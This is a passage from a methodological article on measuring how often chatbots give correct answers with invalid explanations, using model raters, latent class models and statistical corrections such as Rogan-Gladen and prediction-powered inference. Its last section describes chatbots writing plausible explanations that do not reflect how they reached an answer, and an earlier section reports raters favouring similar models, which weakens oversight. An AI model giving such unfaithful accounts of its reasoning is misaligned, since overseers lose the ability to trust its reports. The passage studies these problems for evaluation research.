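### When relying on the key is reasonable

Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a trustworthy key can be rational. Of their 237 solutions, 107 (45%) contained an error. These included only 24 (16%) of the 154 solutions whose answers matched the key, but all 83 of the others. A rater who knows that an answer matches a reliable key therefore has good reason to be less suspicious of the solution.

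A reference answer can also make marking more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that giving models the official solutions reduced their marking errors on school and textbook physics questions. False solutions made the models' marks less accurate, but they still ranked the responses in much the same order as human markers did.

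Relying on the key is therefore reasonable if the key is accurate, some of the answers are wrong, and the user only wants to know which solutions are likely to contain an error. Even a well-known test can have an inaccurate key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with a key that was incorrect or made no physical sense. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key, the rater is in the same position as in the first swapping experiment.

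This defence does not apply when measuring how often correct answers have invalid explanations. Every answer in that calculation matches the answer key, so the match can't help the rater tell valid explanations from invalid ones. It can only make the rater more likely to pass both kinds.

### Checking a model rater for reliance on the answer

The evaluator can have a model rater, like a human one, give its verdict before seeing the key, and should use that verdict to estimate the rate. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the key after a first verdict, the raters flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the solutions they had passed that had a correct answer and an error. Seeing the key also led them to withdraw some correct flags. It did help them locate errors, and they then placed 41.8% at exactly the right step.

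A model can still solve the question itself when the answer key is hidden, as the raters in the study by Sun and colleagues could. Yeadon and colleagues also showed raters the solution one step at a time, so that they could not see the conclusion in advance. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly lower than with the whole solution, partly because each extra step gave the rater another chance to raise a false alarm.

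The evaluator should also report results for correct answers separately. Suppose a rater flags 95 of 100 invalid explanations that accompany wrong answers and 12 of 20 that accompany correct ones. Its overall sensitivity is 107 / 120 = 89%, but the relevant figure is its sensitivity for correct answers, 12 / 20 = 60%. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The report should also give specificity for correct answers, because a rater could catch all 20 invalid explanations by flagging everything.

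Planting flaws is one way to get more cases, but a person needs to check them. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations and then judge their own work. Agreement between the models' verdicts and what they had been asked to write averaged 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored −0.05 and GPT-4o 1.00. The test does not show whether a low-scoring model failed to recognise its flaw or never wrote one.

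Asking for the first false step reveals model raters that flag an explanation without finding its error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses experts' comments to judge both whether a model rater was right to report an error and whether it identified the right one. It also labels errors that invalidate a proof separately from those that can be repaired. Recording the step and the verdict separately is useful here too, because a model rater can find an error and then excuse it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a model named the student's main error but still gave too high a score.

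Finally, the evaluator can change the answer key for a sample of explanations and have the model rate them again. For example, a model could rate 50 invalid explanations for wrong answers twice, once with the true key and once with the chatbot's wrong answer as the key. If it flags 45 the first time and 15 the second, 30 of its flags depended on the key. Rating sound explanations with the true key and then a false one shows how many false alarms a faulty key would cause.

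A rater that passes this check may still be relying on its own answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked models only whether an answer matched a given key, then replaced the key with a wrong answer. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new key was a random answer of the same type, mainly because models often rejected answers that matched the false key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. If a rater's verdicts do not change when the key does, it may be judging the argument, or it may be ignoring the key and relying on its own answer instead. The evaluator can tell which by checking how many invalid explanations for correct answers the rater flags.

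## When two raters share the same mistakes

Two model raters that check only the final answer will agree about nearly every explanation, and they will pass the same invalid ones. To estimate an error rate from an agreement rate, an evaluator has to assume something about how often both raters are wrong at once.

### From agreement to an error rate

Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that their judges' mistakes were independent when they inferred a 5% error rate from 90.4% agreement on the double-graded proofs. If each judge gets a share p of the proofs wrong, both are right on (1 − p)² of them and both are wrong on p². With only two possible verdicts, the judges agree in either case, so

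0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

The solution is p = 0.051. (The equation has a second solution, 0.949, because judges who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often.)

A more general relationship holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. Two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of proofs that both get wrong

The disagreement rate here is 9.6%, so the average error rate is 4.8% plus an unknown amount. Every row of the following table is consistent with 90.4% agreement. The last column assumes the two judges are equally accurate.

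| Proofs that both judges get wrong | Average error rate | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5.1% | 0 |
| 2.0% | 6.8% | 0.24 |
| 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.47 |
| 10.0% | 14.8% | 0.62 |

About 500 proofs had two judges, who disagreed on roughly 48 of them. If the judges' true error rate was 5%, both were wrong on about one proof, and if it was 10%, both were wrong on about 26. The coordinator reviewed only the disagreements and so would not have seen any of those 26.

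Judges can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 19.2% of the proofs contain a well-hidden error that each judge has a 50% chance of missing, and the judges get everything else right. They would disagree on 9.6% of the proofs, as the real judges did, and both would be wrong on 4.8%. Each judge's error rate would be 9.6%, nearly twice the published estimate. Most of the real disagreements came from overlooked errors, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

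Classical test theory also assumes that raters' errors are uncorrelated. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses this assumption to calculate the highest weighted kappa that a perfect scoring model could reach against the average of two human scores. This ceiling is about the square root of the average's reliability, so a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.90. But if both humans give extra marks for length, their errors are correlated, and a model that ignores length will fall short of the ceiling while one that also rewards length could reach it.

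### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Statisticians have developed methods for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed one for errors in patients' medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It could also be applied to ratings of explanations.

1. Guess the probability that each explanation is invalid, for instance from the share of raters who flagged it.
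2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and the overall rate of invalid explanations.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each explanation, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The method assumes *conditional independence*, which means that if an explanation really is invalid, knowing that one rater flagged it does not help predict whether another did. The same is true if the explanation is valid.

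Suppose 10% of explanations are invalid, and three raters each flag 80% of the invalid ones and 10% of the valid ones. A flag from one rater multiplies the odds that an explanation is invalid by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which raises the probability from 10% to 47%. If the raters make mistakes independently, flags from all three multiply the odds by 8³ = 512 and raise the probability to 98%. If the raters are copies of one model, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability stays at 47%.

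Because the copies never disagree, the method would also wrongly estimate that they never make mistakes. Suppose two models make the same mistakes on 10 of 100 explanations, while a human is right about all 100. The method would estimate that both models are perfect and the human is wrong 10% of the time. Even knowing each rater's true accuracy does not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three raters, two of them closely related, in which assuming independence still leads to the wrong label.

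Two raters' verdicts on a single set of explanations don't alone contain enough information for this method to work. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models, starting from 400 human labels.

Hui and Walter found another way to manage with two raters, which is to have them rate two groups of cases. Veterinary researchers use it to evaluate tests for animal diseases. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: the disease is more common in one group than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the tests are conditionally independent. For explanations, the share of a group that both raters flag is

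Se<sub>A</sub> × Se<sub>B</sub> × p + (1 − Sp<sub>A</sub>) × (1 − Sp<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − p)

where p is the group's rate of invalid explanations, and Se and Sp are each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Similar equations give the shares for the other combinations of verdicts. Two groups provide six independent equations, which is just enough to find the six unknowns (two rates, two sensitivities and two specificities). According to a rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, R raters need at least R / (2<sup>R−1</sup> − 1) groups, so three raters need only one.

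In the earlier example, raters A and B judged explanations for 150 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Hui and Walter's method treats these as two groups and estimates that 3.7% of the correct answers have invalid explanations and that each rater catches 98% of the invalid explanations. But the method assumes that A and B find errors equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. In the study by Sun and colleagues, both people and models did worse when the answer was right.

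Suppose instead that A and B never flag a valid explanation for a correct answer. Their verdicts on the 150 correct answers then imply that about 37 explanations (16 × 14 / 6), or 25%, are invalid. A catches 43% of these and B catches 38%. Both sets of estimates fit the counts for the correct answers exactly, although one estimated rate of invalid explanations is almost seven times the other.

Even the 25% depends on conditional independence. If 10 more explanations rely on a false shortcut that both raters accept, all 10 are among the 126 that both passed, and we can't distinguish them from the valid ones using the verdicts alone.

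Medical researchers have the same problem when two tests measure the same substance, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out. In a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but still worked much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An evaluator can add a term for shared errors to the model, but the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*).

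### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably match more often than chance.

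Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Taking a majority vote may therefore not improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

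A model rater that solves the question itself will pass a chatbot's wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the rater, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Earlier studies had found that model raters favour their own output, which is a reason to choose a rater from a different company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters also favour other models that resemble them. Without an answer key, nine model raters marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The researchers measured each rater's similarity to each model with a coefficient like kappa, based on how often the two gave the same answer beyond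 what their accuracy would produce.

All nine raters gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because the researchers could not make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. They also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

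A rater that would use a false rule itself may accept an explanation that relies on it. Neither study tested this directly, because both scored answers rather than explanations.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

When raters' errors are correlated, averaging their verdicts removes less error than averaging the same number of independent verdicts would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with the *effective number* of raters:

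effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. For five raters with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47, so the five are worth about one and a half independent raters. Twenty such raters would be worth 1.61, and no number of them could be worth more than 1 / 0.6 = 1.67.

A correlation of 0.6 between raters' errors means that they are often wrong together. If each of the five raters is wrong 10% of the time and one makes a mistake, the chance that a second makes the same mistake is 64%, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

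Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. They used 400 of these response pairs to compare the newest commercial models with small open ones.

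| Panel | Study | Raters | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

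GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent raters would be. The two most correlated models in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came from different companies, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason in writing before giving a verdict raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

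Repeated votes from one model family are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), correlations within panels of Qwen3 models were 0.94 to 0.97 on one test, and using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong fairly often. Kohli's nine models all gave the same label to 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Across all the pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, the best single model 71.8%, and Dawid and Skene's method 70.7%. Some of these pairs are ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent raters. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, though the comparison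 may favour people because people also set the reference labels.

Counting every vote as a separate observation can make a small difference between chatbots look statistically significant. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was significant when each vote counted separately but not when each pair of responses counted as one observation. If five models each rate 150 explanations, the 750 ratings amount to 150 observations.

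Choosing less similar raters raises the effective number but does not always make the majority vote more accurate. The mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent raters, and its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs. The three commercial models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4, but their majority vote was right on 93.3%. The average correlation can also hide a few raters that make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues reversed some reference labels to simulate this problem, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though more of the majority verdicts were wrong.

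### Outside checks

When raters agree, the label may be right or the raters may share a bias. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that updates the probability of each possibility as more judgements come in. More judgements from similar models may repeat the same bias, so an evaluator also needs evidence from a different source.

One way to detect shared mistakes is to have an expert reread some explanations on which the raters agreed, as well as those they disputed. Suppose an expert rereads a random 42 of the 126 explanations that A and B both passed, and finds three invalid. That suggests about nine invalid explanations among the 126, or 6% of the 150 correct answers. A and B disagreed on 12%, and one of them was wrong each time. If they were right about the six explanations they both flagged, their average error rate is half of that 12% plus the 6% they both got wrong, or 12%. Assuming their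 errors were independent would have given 6.4%. Because the expert found only three cases, the number among the 126 could be anywhere from about 3 to 24. The expert should not know the earlier verdicts and should have more time or knowledge than the raters did, since otherwise all three may miss the same errors.

Planted errors can reveal shared mistakes because the evaluator knows where the errors are. If raters A and B each miss 10 of 50 planted errors, and their misses are independent, about two errors will be missed by both. If both miss the same eight, the correlation between their misses is 0.75. A low correlation is less informative, because the raters may still both miss a kind of error that the evaluator did not think to plant.

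A program such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, and the result does not depend on how convincing a step sounds. But a person or a model first has to translate the chatbot's explanation into that language. The translator may fill a gap without mentioning it, and the program will then accept an argument that the chatbot never gave. The evaluator therefore has to compare the formal steps with the original explanation. A failed translation does not prove that the explanation is invalid, because the translator may have made the mistake.

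The evaluator can also apply the explanation's method to a new question with a known answer. This can expose a false rule that both raters accepted, such as the student's rule for subtraction. When the answer is a prediction, the evaluator can wait for the outcome.

### Forecasters' explanations and later outcomes

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared people's ratings of explanations with later events. The data came from a 2011 to 2015 tournament in which forecasters gave probabilities for political and economic events and could give written reasons. In the last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some explanations from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The researchers analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

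The raters agreed weakly, with an average kappa of 0.24 between two raters. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, kappa was 0.12 and raw agreement was 68.6%. However, each explanation had an average of about 11 ratings, and averaging them would cancel out much of the individual disagreement. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.33, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.84 for the average of 11 ratings.

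Even so, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. It correlated at 0.62 with the explanation's length (the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Averaging more ratings would not remove this preference for longer explanations, because the raters shared it.

The researchers also had GPT-4o score every explanation for 60 features, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias. They used the results of earlier seasons to weight each feature. The combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23. Human raters generally favoured the features associated with accurate forecasts, but they gave too much weight to length and stated facts. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the feature with the largest negative weight for accuracy.

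This comparison was not quite fair to the human raters. The researchers used actual outcomes to choose the weights for GPT-4o's scores, while the raters had only the checklist and their own judgement. The raters also had less chance to notice extreme confidence because, unlike GPT-4o, they did not see the forecaster's probability. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more closely (kappa 0.59) than the human raters did, but the models were scoring specific features rather than overall usefulness.

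One outcome is weak evidence about one explanation, because an event with a 10% probability will sometimes happen. Averaging over many forecasts by the same person reduces this noise. After averaging, the correlation with accuracy was 0.40 for the human ratings and 0.50 for the combined score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results also changed in a later study, when raters instead judged how helpful explanations were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, human ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The combined score, which used the weights from the earlier tournament, had a correlation of 0.16. When the researchers averaged over each forecaster's explanations, the combined score did better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the human ratings.

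## Estimating how often correct answers have invalid explanations

The share of explanations that a rater flags as invalid equals the share that are actually invalid only if false alarms and missed errors cancel out. An evaluator who knows how often the rater makes each kind of mistake can correct the estimate for these errors.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a model rater flags the explanations for 140 of a chatbot's 1,000 correct answers, or 14%. Comparison with human ratings suggests that it flags 60% of invalid explanations (its sensitivity) and passes 92% of valid ones (its specificity). If p is the true rate of invalid explanations, then

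flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model raters. In the example, p is (0.14 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.52 = 11.5%.

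This means about 115 of the 1,000 explanations are invalid, and the rater flags 69 of them. The rater also flags 71 of the 885 valid ones, so only about half of the flags are correct.

If specificity were 88% instead of 92%, the estimate would fall to 0.02 / 0.48 = 4.2%. At 86% the estimate would be zero, and below that it would be negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it by the same four points, from 60% to 56%, would raise the estimate only to 12.5%.

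Specificity matters more because most of the explanations are valid, which is also why false alarms outnumbered real cases in the student data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that break the rules. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false alarm rate is 8%, more than half the measured rate of 14%.

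### How many human ratings the correction needs

Suppose the figures of 60% and 92% come from a random sample of 250 other correct answers by the same chatbot. People judged the explanations of 225 of these answers valid and the other 25 invalid. The model passed 207 of the valid explanations (92%) and flagged 15 of the invalid ones (60%).

With 225 valid explanations, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 88% to 95%. A specificity of 88% would cut the estimate to 4.2%. Each percentage point of error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.7 points. People would have to rate about 2,000 valid explanations to reduce the estimate's uncertainty from specificity alone to 2 points either way.

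The flagged share and sensitivity are uncertain too. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use for the squared standard error is

V = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/v + p² × Se(1 − Se)/u] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged share of n explanations, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and v and u are the numbers of valid and invalid explanations in the human sample. In the example, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the interval for the 11.5% estimate runs from 3% to 20%. Specificity accounts for about half of V. Having the model rate 10,000 explanations instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval from 8.5 points either way to 7.5.

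The 250 human ratings alone give a more precise estimate of 10% (25 in 250), with an interval less than half as wide, from 6.3% to 13.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived a formula for when corrected model ratings beat human ratings alone. If 10% of explanations are invalid, a model rater with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 93%, even if it can rate an unlimited number of explanations. They tested seven model raters on people's preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to meet the formula's requirement, though one was on an easier set of comparisons.

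### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the model's flagged share and subtracts the amount by which the model overcounted in the human sample:

estimate = flagged share of the large set − (flagged share of the human sample − human rate)

The model flagged 33 of the 250 explanations in the human sample (15 invalid and 18 valid), or 13.2%, while people judged 10% invalid. The estimate is therefore 14 − (13.2 − 10) = 10.8%.

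A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the model's ratings count:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged share of the large set − flagged share of the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human ratings alone. The best value depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow the human ones and how many more explanations the model has rated. Here it is 0.33, so the estimate is 10 + 0.33 × 0.8 = 10.3%.

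| Method | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 14.0% | 11.8% to 16.2% |
| Human ratings alone | 10.0% | 6.3% to 13.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 11.5% | 3.1% to 20.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.8% | 6.1% to 15.5% |
| PPI++ | 10.3% | 6.9% to 13.6% |

The uncorrected share has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the model's mistakes. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives a wider interval than the human ratings alone because it gives full weight to a rather inaccurate model. PPI++ gives a slightly narrower interval than the human ratings alone, and the model's 1,000 ratings help about as much as 50 more human ratings would. If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, they would help about as much as 340 more.

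Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also show that for yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under the same assumptions. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, such as 5%, can instead use the test described in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which estimates the model rater's error rates from human labels and then allows for them when testing the model's ratings.

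### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-rated sample has the same mix of valid and invalid explanations as the large set. Suppose the evaluator instead collected 125 of each, to measure sensitivity better. The model would flag 75 of the invalid explanations and 10 of the valid ones, or 34% of the sample, while human raters would mark 50% as invalid. The estimate would be 14 − (34 − 50) = 30%, nearly three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 11.5%, because the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. If the evaluator knows how the sample was drawn, weighting the ratings also solves the problem.

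The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when sensitivity or specificity differs between the human sample and the large set. This happens if the human sample includes wrong answers, whose explanations are easier to recognize as invalid. In the earlier example of a rater that relied on the answer, sensitivity was 89% over all answers but 60% for correct ones. Using 89% instead of 60% here would lower the estimate from 11.5% to 7.4%.

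The corrected rate can also be wrong if the human sample comes from other questions or another chatbot. A rater that passes 92% of one chatbot's valid explanations might pass only 88% of a second chatbot's because the second's are terser. If the rater flagged 14% of each chatbot's explanations, the true rates of invalid explanations would be 11.5% and 4.2%, but a correction based on the first chatbot would give 11.5% for both.

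*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can reverse a comparison between two models when it uses one set of checked answers for both. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimate was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

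This happened because Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error. PPI++, with separate checked answers for each model, put Gemma ahead, but the lead of about 15 points was still too large.

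Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, but a small difference does not guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the rater, and the intervals for that gap excluded zero.

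None of these methods can correct for errors that people and the model both miss, which would make every estimate in the table too low.

### Published rates

Published rates of correct answers with invalid explanations range from under 1% to 84%. The highest come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which tested three small open models on science, arithmetic and general knowledge. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues found the lowest in *Beg to Differ* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and government in six languages. Dekoninck and colleagues graded proofs for 112 competition problems, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used competition mathematics. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4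 vision in medicine* (2024) tested GPT-4V on a medical journal's image quizzes.

| Study | An explanation counts as invalid if | Rate among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | It points to a different option or to none | 0.6% to 8.9% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | The proof would earn fewer than 5 of 7 points | 8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to almost 30% (o3) |
| Mang and colleagues | It reaches the answer by an unsound process | 14% (GPT-5) to 48% (o4-mini) |
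| *Hidden flaws* | It misreads the image, or its medical knowledge or reasoning is flawed | 35.5% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Its reasoning scores below 0.8 | 50% to 69% (averages for each model) |

For Dekoninck and colleagues' study, each rate is the share of a model's final-answer accuracy that the model lost when its proof also had to be valid. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

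These rates can't be ranked against each other, partly because the definitions differ so much. Ovalle and colleagues removed the final answer from each explanation and had a rater work out which option the rest supported. They instructed the rater to name the most likely option even if the support was weak or confused, so an explanation built on false statements could pass. Mang and colleagues were much stricter and counted even errors that do not affect the answer as unsound reasoning. The definition alone can change a rate more than tenfold, as it did for the 24 physics solutions. A cut-off other than 0.8 would also have changed the rates for the small models.

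The rate also depends on the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in two of the studies, with a rate of 8% in one and 30% (8 of 27) in the other. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Other models are likely to reason badly on such questions too. Dekoninck and colleagues did not select questions this way, but they had models try again after a wrong answer, so their sample includes some correct answers that took several attempts. These may be more likely to have bad proofs.

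Some of the rates also depend on raters whose accuracy is poorly known. Ovalle and colleagues' rater was Llama 4 Scout, one of the six models they tested. They compared it with people on only 24 explanations, and it chose the same option for 15. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of sound explanations, those errors alone would account for the lowest rate. The newer *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, from October 2026, used two Claude models to label explanations for GPT-5.2's correct answers in Spanish health examinations. Their kappa was 0.42 on whether the explanations were faithful, and no clinician checked the labels.

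Even within one study, the models' rates may not be comparable, because each model gets a different set of questions right. A weaker model's correct answers may be mostly to easy questions, which are also easier to explain. Comparing two chatbots only on questions that both answered correctly avoids this but leaves fewer cases. Small numbers are already a problem in Mang and colleagues' study, where GPT-5's rate is 4 out of 29 (95% confidence interval about 5% to 31%).

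### A reporting template

Fiedler advises evaluators to state whether a rate is corrected, how they checked the rater, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. The template below, filled in with the running example, adds details that make published rates hard to compare when they are left out. To compare two chatbots, evaluators need human ratings and the model rater's accuracy for each chatbot separately.

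| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Chatbot and questions | Exact version; 1,400 algebra questions drawn at random from pupils' homework, one response each |
| Correct answers | 1,250, using a key that two teachers checked |
| Definition of invalid | The answer no longer follows once false statements and everything relying on them are removed; explanations too brief to establish the answer also count |
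| Human ratings | Random 250 of the 1,250; two raters, working separately and without the key |
| Human agreement before adjudication | Both valid 215, both invalid 17, only A valid 10, only B valid 8 |
| Human verdicts after adjudication | 225 valid, 25 invalid |
| Model ratings | Exact version and prompt; no key; flagged 140 of the other 1,000 |
| Model's sensitivity, correct answers only | 15 of 25, or 60% (41% to 77%) |
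| Model's specificity, correct answers only | 207 of 225, or 92% (88% to 95%) |
| Estimated rate and method | 10.3% (6.9% to 13.6%), PPI++ |
| What the interval leaves out | The choice of human raters, and errors that they missed |

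## What ratings of the text cannot show

Suppose a chatbot answers (-8) - (-5) with "-3, because subtracting -5 means adding 5, and -8 + 5 = -3". Two raters who never make mistakes would both pass this explanation. But the chatbot may have used the student's false rule, or remembered the answer from its training data, and then written out the textbook argument. The text would be the same in each case, so the raters would still pass it. They can establish that the explanation is valid, but not that it is faithful to how the chatbot reached its answer.

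Raters can sometimes find evidence in the text that an explanation is unfaithful. If the stated steps lead to -13 and the chatbot answers -3, something other than those steps must have produced the answer. But when the steps do lead to the answer, raters can't tell from the text whether the chatbot used them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility. To judge faithfulness, a rater would have to compare the explanation with the model's process, and anyone who already understood that process would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct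 labels to train or check the raters, so better rubrics and more raters don't help.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show which words the system had relied on.

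In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness based on changing models' internal activity. The sample was small, and larger models generally wrote better explanations, so the correlation may reflect differences between models. It doesn't establish that a model's most convincing explanations are its most faithful ones.

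### Asking people how they reached an answer

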